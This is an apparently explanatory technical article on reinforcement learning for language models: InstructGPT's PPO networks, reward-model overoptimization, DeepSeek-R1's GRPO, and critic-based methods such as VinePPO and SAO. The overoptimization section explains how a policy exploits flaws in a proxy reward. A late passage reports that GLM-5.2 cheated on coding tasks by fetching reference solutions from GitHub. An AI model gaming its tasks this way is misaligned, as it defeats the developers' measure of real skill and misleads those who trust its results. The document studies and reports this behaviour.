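In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to general instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, a family of models trained to predict text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written replies to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs, and the reward model learned from all of them together. Its loss for each pair is

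$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y<sub>w</sub> is the preferred reply, y<sub>l</sub> is the other one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability, as in Christiano's formula. Finally, PPO trained the language model on 31,000 prompts from OpenAI's customers, with β = 0.02 and no discount. The result was InstructGPT.

PPO training involves four networks:

| | Actor | Critic | Reward model | Reference model |
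|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt and reply so far | Prompt and reply so far | Prompt and finished reply | Prompt and reply so far |
| Output | A probability for each possible next token | The predicted return from this point on | One score | A probability for each possible next token |
| Starts as | GPT-3 after imitating human replies | A copy of the reward model | A smaller GPT-3 model, then trained on human rankings | A copy of the actor |
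| Changes during PPO | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| After PPO | Answers users | No further use in answering | Can score other replies or learn from new rankings | No further use in answering |

The actor came in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. The critic and the reward model each had 6 billion, whatever the actor's size. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it a poor starting point for a critic. Running a reward model and critic of that size would also have made PPO need much more compute. With the largest actor, the four networks still had 362 billion parameters in total, though only the actor's 175 billion are needed to answer a user.

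### Why the reward model is not the critic

InstructGPT's reward model and critic are easy to confuse because they have the same design and size, each outputs a single number, and the critic starts with the reward model's parameters. But the reward model scores a finished reply, while the critic predicts from an unfinished one how much reward is still to come, which is the expected final score minus the expected KL penalty for the remaining tokens.

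Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the actor has written "The capital of Australia is". The reward model gives the finished answer 1 if the next word is Canberra and −1 if it is Sydney. If the actor picks Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney the rest of the time, the critic should predict 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at this point, ignoring the KL penalty. If more training raises the actor's rate of picking Canberra to 90%, the critic should predict 0.8. The critic therefore has to be updated as the actor changes, even though the reward model stays fixed.

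Errors in the reward model and the critic have different effects. If the reward model scores Sydney above Canberra, training will teach the actor to say Sydney. If the critic predicts 0.1 instead of 0.4, the advantages become noisier, but at λ = 1 the average update still favours Canberra.

The rules of Go determine the reward for a Go program, as the reward model does for InstructGPT. In both systems, the critic estimates the final result from an unfinished game or response.

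### A four-token reply

Suppose a reply has four tokens, the reward model's score is 0.8, and β is 0.1. At each token, the log-probability ratio compares the actor's probability for that token with the reference model's. A value of 0.5 means the actor's probability was about 1.65 times the reference model's, since e<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 1.65, and a negative value means it was lower.

Each token's reward is −0.1 times its ratio, and the last token's reward also includes the score. The fourth token's reward is therefore 0.05 + 0.8 = 0.85. With λ = 1, the advantage is the return minus the critic's value.

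| Token | Log-probability ratio | Reward | Return from here | Critic's value before it | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.15 |

The reply turned out better than the critic predicted at every point, so all four advantages are positive and PPO makes each token more likely. The first token gets the strongest update because the critic's prediction was lowest at the start.

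The TD errors, which show where the improvement came from, are 0.05, 0.10, 0 and 0.15. The third token raised the critic's prediction from 0.6 to 0.7 but incurred a KL penalty of 0.1, so its TD error is 0. Its advantage of 0.15 comes entirely from the good result at the end. Stiennon and colleagues used λ = 0.95, which would change the four advantages only slightly, to about 0.27, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.15.

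Ouyang and colleagues describe the task as a "bandit" problem, meaning a single decision followed by a reward, with the whole reply as the decision. But they apply the critic and a per-token penalty with each token as a step. With no discount, the total reward is the same either way. In the example it is 0.70, the score of 0.8 minus 0.1 times the sum of the ratios. The critic divides the credit among the tokens. Training for DeepSeek-R1 and other later models uses no critic and gives every token in a reply the same credit.

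### How well InstructGPT worked

Labelers compared the models' replies to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). When GPT-3's prompt included examples of good replies, they preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

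Most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of imitating human replies and reinforcement learning. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model that had learned only by imitation comes closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, and InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time. None of the experiments removed the critic, so they don't show how much it contributed.

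Labelers who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. On tasks where the answer should come only from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful ones, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

PPO also made the model worse on some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translating French into English. Raising the KL coefficient did not fully fix this, and it lowered the reward. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the PPO updates worked better, and the InstructGPT models include this change.

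Some of InstructGPT's faults probably came from the reward. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges so much partly because they told labelers to reward humility, and the reward model learned to do the same. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer was that there were "many theories", and it listed several. Ouyang and colleagues think this happened because few training prompts contained false premises.

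The reinforcement learning took much less computation than the original training. PPO for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for a day), while training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it said it had trained with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection.

### When the score rises and the replies get worse

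A reward model learns from a limited set of replies. As PPO changes the actor, its replies become less like that set, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Stiennon and colleagues measured this effect, which researchers call overoptimization, by training several summarization actors against the same early reward model with different KL penalties. Labelers liked the summaries better after a little training, but with more training the summaries got worse while the reward model predicted that they were still improving. Eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

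Measuring overoptimization precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then used PPO to train an actor against each proxy, with no KL penalty, and could check the gold score as often as they liked.

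The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve for PPO is close to

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. By 55 it is back to where it started. The proxy's own score keeps rising, so someone watching only that number would see no reason to stop.

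They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the proxy picks its favourite. No training is involved, but the gold score again rose and fell, along a slightly different curve:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up well when they tested it with n up to 60,000. The same problem appears without PPO, an actor update or a critic, so its source is the reward model.

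Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter actor gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not improve the score at any given KL divergence. They compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that this result may depend on their settings. The result is compatible with the gibberish of 2019, which came from a model trained with neither a penalty nor an early stop.

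Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from replies unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may learn that length is good in itself, and the actor will then write answers far longer than anyone wants. Random noise in the proxy's scores is a weaker explanation because, under simple assumptions, it makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's but can't make the gold score fall.

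A more accurate critic would not solve this problem, because the critic is trained to predict the reward model's score, including any mistakes in it. If the reward model overrates long answers, a perfect critic will correctly predict high scores for them and help the actor learn to write them. KataGo had the opposite problem with rings of stones, where the reward was right but the critic was wrong.

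The gold model stands in for people, and real preferences may behave differently, particularly since the gold and proxy models are so alike. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the actor directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the share of comparisons won by the trained model's replies also rose and then fell. Gao's formula for PPO fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for the length of the replies did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

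It is less clear how much human data is needed to prevent overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found a clean pattern for the size of the reward model but not for the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out this gap and aims to measure how overoptimization limits the performance training can reach.

### Chat models since InstructGPT

Developers have since shown that training can work without some of the four networks. Direct alignment methods need neither a reward model nor a critic. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it trained its R1 model with GRPO, which drops the critic but keeps a reference model. Some developers brought the critic back in 2025 and 2026.

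The terms have changed less than the methods. The *Definitions & Background* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), still defines the value function, the advantage and the reference model among its basic terms. It also notes that people who work on preference training use "on-policy" loosely, to include replies from an earlier stage of the same model as well as its current version.

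Knowing that a company used RLHF therefore isn't enough to tell whether it used a critic. Developers of commercial chat models often publish little else about their training, so it isn't publicly known how many of today's chat models still learn the way InstructGPT did. The clearest evidence comes from developers that release their models' parameters along with a technical report.

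## DeepSeek-R1: training a language model without a critic

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes both its models' parameters and reports on how it trained them. Its R1 model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers a mathematics or programming question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1* that they trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the average score of those answers replaces a critic's prediction. Direct preference optimization uses neither rollouts nor a critic, because it learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.

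### Why DeepSeek dropped the critic

The first reason was the memory and computation that a critic requires. PPO's critic is usually a second language model about as large as the actor, and it has to be run and trained on every batch. Training a 7-billion-parameter critic takes 112 gigabytes of memory, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI reduced these requirements for the largest InstructGPT by pairing it with a much smaller critic. The model that DeepSeek trained into R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

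Critics are also hard to train on text. *DeepSeekMath* points out that the reward usually arrives only at the last token, but the critic has to predict accurately at every token before it. Guo and colleagues add that long reasoning makes this harder, because the model may later correct an early mistake. The value of a partial answer is the share of its possible continuations that end correctly, so when the answer contains a mistake, the critic has to judge how likely the model is to notice it, perhaps thousands of tokens later. If the critic's predictions drift, the advantages drift too, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes, and the actor learns from the errors.

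The *Nature* version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), compares GRPO with PPO in its supplement. Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model on competition mathematics with each method. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, a common default, but nearly matched it at λ = 1. An inaccurate critic would produce this pattern, because its errors can bias the update only when λ is below 1. Guo and colleagues still preferred GRPO because it needs no separate critic model and no tuning of λ.

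### Scoring a group of answers

For each question, the model writes G answers, which receive rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>G</sub>. The advantage of answer i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Every token in the answer gets this advantage. The rest of the update is close to PPO's, with the same probability ratio and clipping.

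Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Strictly, the group mean breaks the rule for baselines, because it includes the reward it is subtracted from. A leave-one-out baseline averages only the other answers. For a correct answer, one of the other seven is correct, so the advantage is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.857. For a wrong answer, two of the other seven are correct, so it is 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.286. Ahmadian and colleagues used this baseline in a 2024 method called RLOO. The choice matters little in practice because, as Venkatraman and colleagues point out, subtracting the full mean gives (G − 1)/G times the leave-one-out advantage. For a correct answer here, that is 7/8 of 0.857,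 or 0.75. The update is slightly smaller but points in the same direction.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much each question counts.

| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO, correct answer | GRPO, wrong answer | Leave-one-out, correct answer | Leave-one-out, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1 | −0.143 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.857 | −0.286 |
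| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.571 | −0.571 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.143 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a rare success a large weight, but it also magnifies trivial differences. If four answers score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed completely and four had succeeded. *Follow the Winners* (2026) gives this as one reason a later version of GRPO omits the division.

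When all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A critic could still provide a signal. If it had predicted a reward of 0.7 and all eight answers failed, each would get an advantage of −0.7 at the start.

### Training R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues first trained R1-Zero, which went straight from ordinary text prediction to reinforcement learning without imitating worked solutions. A program checked whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning was in the required format. The team avoided learned reward models for these reasoning problems because the actor tends to find and exploit their flaws in large-scale training. With no critic or reward model, training R1-Zero required only two of the four networks used for InstructGPT, the actor and the reference model.

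In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Answers could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. The team reports no run of this size with a critic, so the result shows that a critic was unnecessary, but not whether one would have helped. R1 went through further stages, including imitation of worked examples and some training with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and scored 79.8% on the same test.

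Unlike InstructGPT, GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the actor's loss. Guo and colleagues think InstructGPT's penalty may discourage long answers because it adds up with each token. They also replaced the reference model with the latest actor every 400 steps so the model could move far from its starting point over a long run.

R1's first stage of reinforcement learning clipped the probability ratio much more loosely than usual. With ε = 10, the upper limit was 11, compared with 1.2 in typical PPO. The team found that a low limit cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse.

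Other developers soon took up the approach. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) names the open reasoning model QwQ-32B as one example.

### The same credit for every token

Kazemnejad and colleagues give an example where GRPO's single advantage does not identify the step that went wrong. The problem is to find g(4), given that f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x. The model needed to find the x for which f(x) is 4, but it started to find f(4) instead. They estimate that its chance of answering correctly fell by 0.6 at that step and did not change at any other. GRPO would give every step the same negative advantage, including the first, which only repeats part of the question.

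Correct and wrong answers both tend to repeat the question, so over many answers the updates to those tokens largely cancel. Giving every token the same credit doesn't bias the policy gradient, but it adds noise, so the model needs more answers to learn the same thing.

The original GRPO formula introduces a length bias because it averages over the tokens in each answer. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, each token carries a weight of −0.0058 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.000058 when it has 10,000. Yari and Koto (2026) explain in *AMIR-GRPO* that this averaging weakens the penalty on long wrong answers and favours short correct ones.

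Groups can also slow training. *Li²SAO* (2026) points out that the system cannot compute the group's mean until the slowest answer is finished. By then, the actor may have changed since it wrote the other answers.

### Testing a critic against fresh rollouts

If assigning credit to individual steps is so useful, dropping the critic should have done more harm. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked whether PPO's critic had been assigning that credit.

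A language model can restart from any point in an answer, because the state is just text. The team had the model finish each partial answer 256 times and took the share of correct results as the partial answer's true value. They compared these values with the predictions of a critic trained with PPO alongside a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and gradually rose to 65%.

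The critic did worse at comparing steps. For most of training, it was barely better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point. Its errors were also larger later in the answers, perhaps because those parts varied more and looked less like its training data.

The critic's predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in true values across the team's tasks, so it seemed well trained by the usual measure. But a critic can score well on that measure by separating easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help it compare two steps in the same solution.

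The team's own method, VinePPO, replaces the critic with nine fresh rollouts from each step. Its estimates were accurate 70% to 90% of the time. Nine rollouts can only give multiples of one ninth, so the estimate for a partial answer with a true value of exactly 0.5 always counts as inaccurate. The high accuracy therefore depends on many partial answers being almost certain to succeed or fail.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both competition problems and school word problems. The extra rollouts made each training step slower, but VinePPO needed fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on the competition problems.

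| | 1.1-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step, compared with PPO | Up to 5 times as long | Up to 2 times as long |
| Steps to match PPO's best accuracy | About 9 times fewer | About 2.8 times fewer |
| Total time to match it | About 3 times less | About 1.5 times less |

These results suggest that credit for individual steps helps, but that PPO's critic provided little of it. That would explain why GRPO could drop the critic with so little loss in performance. However, the answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and restarting from every step of an answer as long as R1's would take far more computation. The test also covers only one way of training a critic, and developers have since found better ones.

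### Does GRPO still have a critic?

GRPO has no network that predicts rewards, but the group mean estimates what a critic would predict, which is the average reward the current policy earns on this question. This is V(s) when the state is the prompt alone. Venkatraman and colleagues even describe the leave-one-out mean as a value function that needs no training. They call it privileged because it uses the rewards of other answers, which are unavailable to the actor.

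Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, work out how good this substitute is. For a simplified GRPO that uses the leave-one-out baseline and no standard deviation, they show that the gradient is an average over all pairs of answers. The pair i and j contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\big)\,(r_i-r_j)$$

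where x is the question and y<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>j</sub> are the two answers. Each pair shifts probability towards the answer with the higher reward. Eight answers make 28 pairs, and if two of the answers are correct, only the 12 pairs that combine a correct answer with a wrong one contribute anything.

Statisticians call this kind of average a U-statistic, and its known properties give the expected squared error of the gradient for one question:

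$$\text{error} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{oracle}}}{G} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{G^2}\right)$$

The first term is the error of an ideal "oracle" method that knows the question's true value. The second is the extra error from estimating that value from the group, and it shrinks faster than the first as the group grows. Zhou and colleagues consider it negligible for groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*. But larger groups are not always better, because a fixed total number of answers then covers fewer questions.

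Under some assumptions, Zhou and colleagues also prove that no baseline that depends only on the prompt can do better than GRPO's as the group grows. The proof does not cover a critic that revises its prediction as the answer develops. The group mean is a good estimate of how hard the question is, but it does not measure how well an answer is going. In the g(4) example, it would stay the same after the mistake, while an accurate critic's prediction would drop.

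In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue that information about value is present in another form. They note that REINFORCE and PPO also work surprisingly well on language models, so GRPO's group mean cannot be the whole explanation.

The argument starts with an imaginary model whose outputs vary smoothly instead of being separate tokens. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients in a neural network, could then work backwards from the reward to calculate how a small change in the model's internal state at each position would change the return. Averaged over many rollouts, this is the gradient of V with respect to that state.

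A real language model has to choose a single token, which breaks this chain. But language models also use attention, which lets later positions draw directly on the internal states of earlier ones, and gradients can flow back along that route. Asadulaev and colleagues derive a bound on what is lost at each token. The bound is proportional to the square root of the policy's entropy, so little is lost when the model is nearly certain of the next token. The guarantee is weakest when the model is undecided, which may well be when credit matters most.

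Asadulaev and colleagues tested the idea on 20 checkpoints saved during the original training of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The model had to copy one of four labels, and the reward was the probability it gave to the right one. For each checkpoint, they calculated a score from the strength of the value signal and the room left for improvement. The rank correlation between this score and the improvement from GRPO was about 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They describe the set-up as partly toy-like. Because the reward depends on a single token, the experiment provides little evidence about assigning credit within a long answer.

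Even if the hypothesis is right, this signal cannot do everything a critic does, because it is a direction in which to change the model's internal state and provides no number to subtract from the return. GRPO still multiplies every token's contribution within an answer by the same advantage, and the link to V appears only in the average over many answers. Asadulaev and colleagues also cite *Learning Without Critics?*, a 2025 study by Bryan de Oliveira and colleagues, as evidence that group averages generally can't replace a critic in standard reinforcement learning tasks.

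## GLM-5.2 and the return of the critic

GRPO needs several finished attempts at the same question. These take little compute for a mathematics problem, but much more for an agent, a language model that works through a long task by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai went back to using a critic to train GLM-5.2, an open model for coding and other agent work. The model has 750 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token. NVIDIA (2026) dates its release to June 16.

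The education company DeepLearning.AI describes the change in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* as a switch to PPO, with a critic that judges each attempt individually. The method is called single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO). *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why it uses only one rollout per task.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

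An agent repairing a program may finish in a few turns or take hundreds. If training stops until every rollout is done, many GPUs sit idle while the longest rollouts finish. Asynchronous training avoids this by generating rollouts and updating the model at the same time, so each rollout can enter a batch soon after it ends.

Using groups reintroduces waiting, because GRPO needs the mean reward of the whole group before it can train on any response in it. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training times on eight GPUs, with four generating text and four training. On mathematics problems, 500 training steps took 51.5 hours with GRPO and 31.8 hours with single rollouts, even though the single-rollout method also trained a critic. Moving two more GPUs to generation cut GRPO's time to 36.4 hours, so much of the gap came from the original split of GPUs.

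Some tasks can't supply a group. A program can reset a code repository and try again, but it can't put a real user back at the same point in a conversation. *EAU* (2026), a study of agents that work with users, gives this as a reason for choosing PPO with a critic.

A critic predicts the baseline from the state, so one attempt per task is enough. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, a batch of 128 attempts covers 128 tasks with SAO and 16 with GRPO. But if the critic predicts poorly, there are no other attempts at the same task to provide a baseline, and critics had performed poorly on long answers.

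### Repairs from 2025

SAO builds on two earlier attempts to fix the critic, VC-PPO by Yufeng Yuan and colleagues and VAPO by Yu Yue and colleagues. VC-PPO starts with value pretraining, in which the actor stays fixed while the critic learns to predict the scores of the actor's answers. The critic therefore already has some skill when the actor starts to change.

VC-PPO also uses separate values of λ for the actor and the critic. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) explains why this helps. If λ is below 1, the critic's training target includes its own earlier predictions, so the critic can match the target closely while predicting the real reward badly. With λ = 1, the target for every token is the final reward. The actor can still use a lower λ to reduce noise.

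VAPO adjusts the actor's λ to the length L of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

where α is a constant. To see why length matters, take the first token of a 1,000-token answer with a single reward at the end. At a fixed λ of 0.99, the real reward has a weight of 0.99<sup>999</sup>, or about 0.004%, in the estimated return. The critic's predictions at later tokens supply the rest. With α = 1.5, λ is about 0.9993 and the real reward gets about 51%. It gets almost the same share in an answer of 100 or 10,000 tokens.

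Bai and colleagues work out how much bias the critic's errors cause. If e<sub>k</sub> is its error at token k, the bias in the policy gradient is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{t<k}\lambda^{k-t-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;e_k\right]$$

At λ = 1 this is zero, whatever the errors. But the formula assumes that λ is fixed in advance. VAPO's λ depends on the answer's length, which depends on tokens the actor has yet to write. Bai and colleagues therefore warn that even a perfect critic no longer guarantees an unbiased gradient.

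Small differences in λ can matter a lot when answers are long. Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering it from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training on answers of up to 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek had compared only 0.95 and 1, so it could easily have missed the useful range.

### The critic in SAO

Hou and colleagues pretrain SAO's critic on much more data and set the actor's λ by VAPO's formula, with α = 1.5. During reinforcement learning, they update the critic twice for each actor update so that its predictions can keep up with the changing policy. Konda and Tsitsiklis also assumed that the critic learns faster than the actor in their early convergence analysis.

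The critic's gradients were much larger than the actor's, and most of the instability came from the critic's attention layers, which determine what information each position takes from earlier text. The team froze the attention layers, reasoning that they had already learned to find the relevant text, and trained the other layers.

An agent's rollout also contains a lot of text that the agent did not write, such as error messages and the contents of files. Ordinary GAE would treat every token of this text as a step. SAO skips it and connects the last token of one action to the first token of the next:

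$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{start of next action}) - V(\text{end of this action})$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 at the end of a command that runs tests. The tests print 2,000 tokens, and the critic predicts 0.8 when the agent starts to write again. With γ = 1 and no reward yet, the TD error is 0.3, and all of it is credited to the command. If GAE stepped through the printed text with λ = 0.999, only about 14% of a rise at the end of the text would be credited to the command. The critic would also have to make predictions in the middle of an error message.

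The team tried giving each turn a single value instead of giving each token its own. After 400 steps, this scored 85.8% or 87.3% on the 2025 AIME, depending on how they calculated the value, compared with 89.8% when each token had its own value.

SAO's other main change is to PPO's clipping. SAO divides the current policy's probability for a token by the probability recorded when the agent wrote it. If the ratio is outside a set range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics experiments), the token has no effect on the update. Standard PPO would still let such a token affect the update if that moved its probability back towards the recorded value.

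### How much the critic added

Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter model, using mathematics problems with a Python tool and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. They also ran GRPO with the new clipping, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% | 23.0% |
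| Standard GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | – |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 29.8% |

On mathematics, most of the improvement over standard GRPO came from the clipping. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its scores in the table are from before then. SAO and the improved GRPO were about level until step 400, when SAO pulled ahead. On SWE-Bench Verified, the difference between 29.8% and 27.0% is 14 repairs out of 500, which is weak evidence by itself.

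The case for a critic is stronger when there is no group of answers to compare. When the team replaced the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same question, accuracy was 79.8% on AIME and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, close to the model's starting scores. With one critic update per actor update instead of two, the scores fell to 95.0% and 69.8%. Training the attention layers cut the AIME score to 90.6% but barely changed the BeyondAIME score. An unmodified version of VAPO collapsed after about 90 steps.

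In another experiment, the model wrote in one of several styles, and the rewarded style changed during training. A baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards lagged after each change because it still included rewards for the old style. SAO's critic adjusted faster, and the model trained with it earned higher rewards.

Hou and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to smaller models or to tasks with short rollouts and frequent rewards. They say Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2 but give no comparison at that size, so the critic's contribution to the released model is unknown. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an improved version that, according to SemiAnalysis, has the same base and differs only in its later training.

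A better critic also does not fix faults in the reward. DeepLearning.AI reports that GLM-5.2 cheated on coding tasks more often than its predecessor, for example by fetching reference solutions from GitHub. Z.ai had to filter suspicious tool calls and return dummy data when a second model classified them as shortcuts.

### A reproduction without the pretrained critic

Z.ai has not released SAO's pretrained critic or the process that produced it. In October 2026, Bai and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com rebuilt the method without a pretrained critic. Their critic began as a copy of the actor and was trained for only ten steps before the actor started learning. They trained models with 4 billion parameters and averaged the results over three years of AIME problems.

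| Training step | Reasoning, GRPO's lead | With a Python tool, GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.9 points | 6.0 points |
| 200 | 11.1 points | not given |
| 500 | 1.7 points | −1.4 points |

GRPO stayed ahead when the model wrote a single answer, but training with a critic did slightly better when the model could call Python over several turns. Bai and colleagues attribute the slow start to the untrained critic. They measured its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. When the actor began to learn, it was about −3 for reasoning and −5 for tool use, so the critic was adding noise.

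This explanation fits the tool task better than the reasoning task. On the tool task, the model fell behind immediately and caught up as the critic improved. On the reasoning task, the gap appeared after about step 50, when the critic's explained variance was already positive. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic helps less within a single answer than across a series of tool calls, where it can distinguish a good plan from a later mistake.

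Their own method, Li²SAO, starts with groups of eight rollouts and switches to single rollouts once the critic is ready, which took about 140 steps. In the first stage, the actor learns from GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict each reward minus the group's mean. The critic therefore can't do well just by recognizing easy questions, a weakness Kazemnejad and colleagues had found in PPO's critic. Li²SAO finished 3.4 points ahead of GRPO on reasoning and 2.8 points ahead with the Python tool.

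The team also trained two 30-billion-parameter models to repair software and tested them on SWE-Bench Verified.

| Method | General model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.6% | 49.2% |
| GRPO | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| SAO without the pretrained critic | 25.4% | 53.2% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 25.8% | 53.6% |
| Li²SAO | 27.2% | 54.2% |

The methods rank in the same order for both models, but some gaps are tiny. The reproduced SAO beat GRPO by four repairs with one model and two with the other.

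### Finding what makes a critic unstable

In August 2026 Qi and colleagues looked for the causes of instability by changing one part of the training at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems, so failure would point to a problem in the training itself.

Training with standard PPO collapsed even with λ = 1. PPO's clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability, so in one round a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but a probability of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. DPPO, which limits the absolute change instead, made training stable. Training became unstable again at λ = 0.99, where errors in the critic matter more, so the team used that setting to test further fixes.

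The critic often predicted rewards that were impossible, above 1 or below 0. Qi and colleagues kept its predictions within range by passing its raw output z through a curve:

$$V = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(z)$$

For example, a raw output of 10 becomes 0.97. This conversion stabilized training, and using the final reward as the critic's target made training faster and steadier.

They also stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, a common step in PPO. When a model gets nearly everything right, its advantages and updates should both shrink toward zero. If the advantages are all around 0.01, rescaling brings them back to around 1 and magnifies the noise. Without rescaling, the model learned the training problems about as well and did better on AIME.

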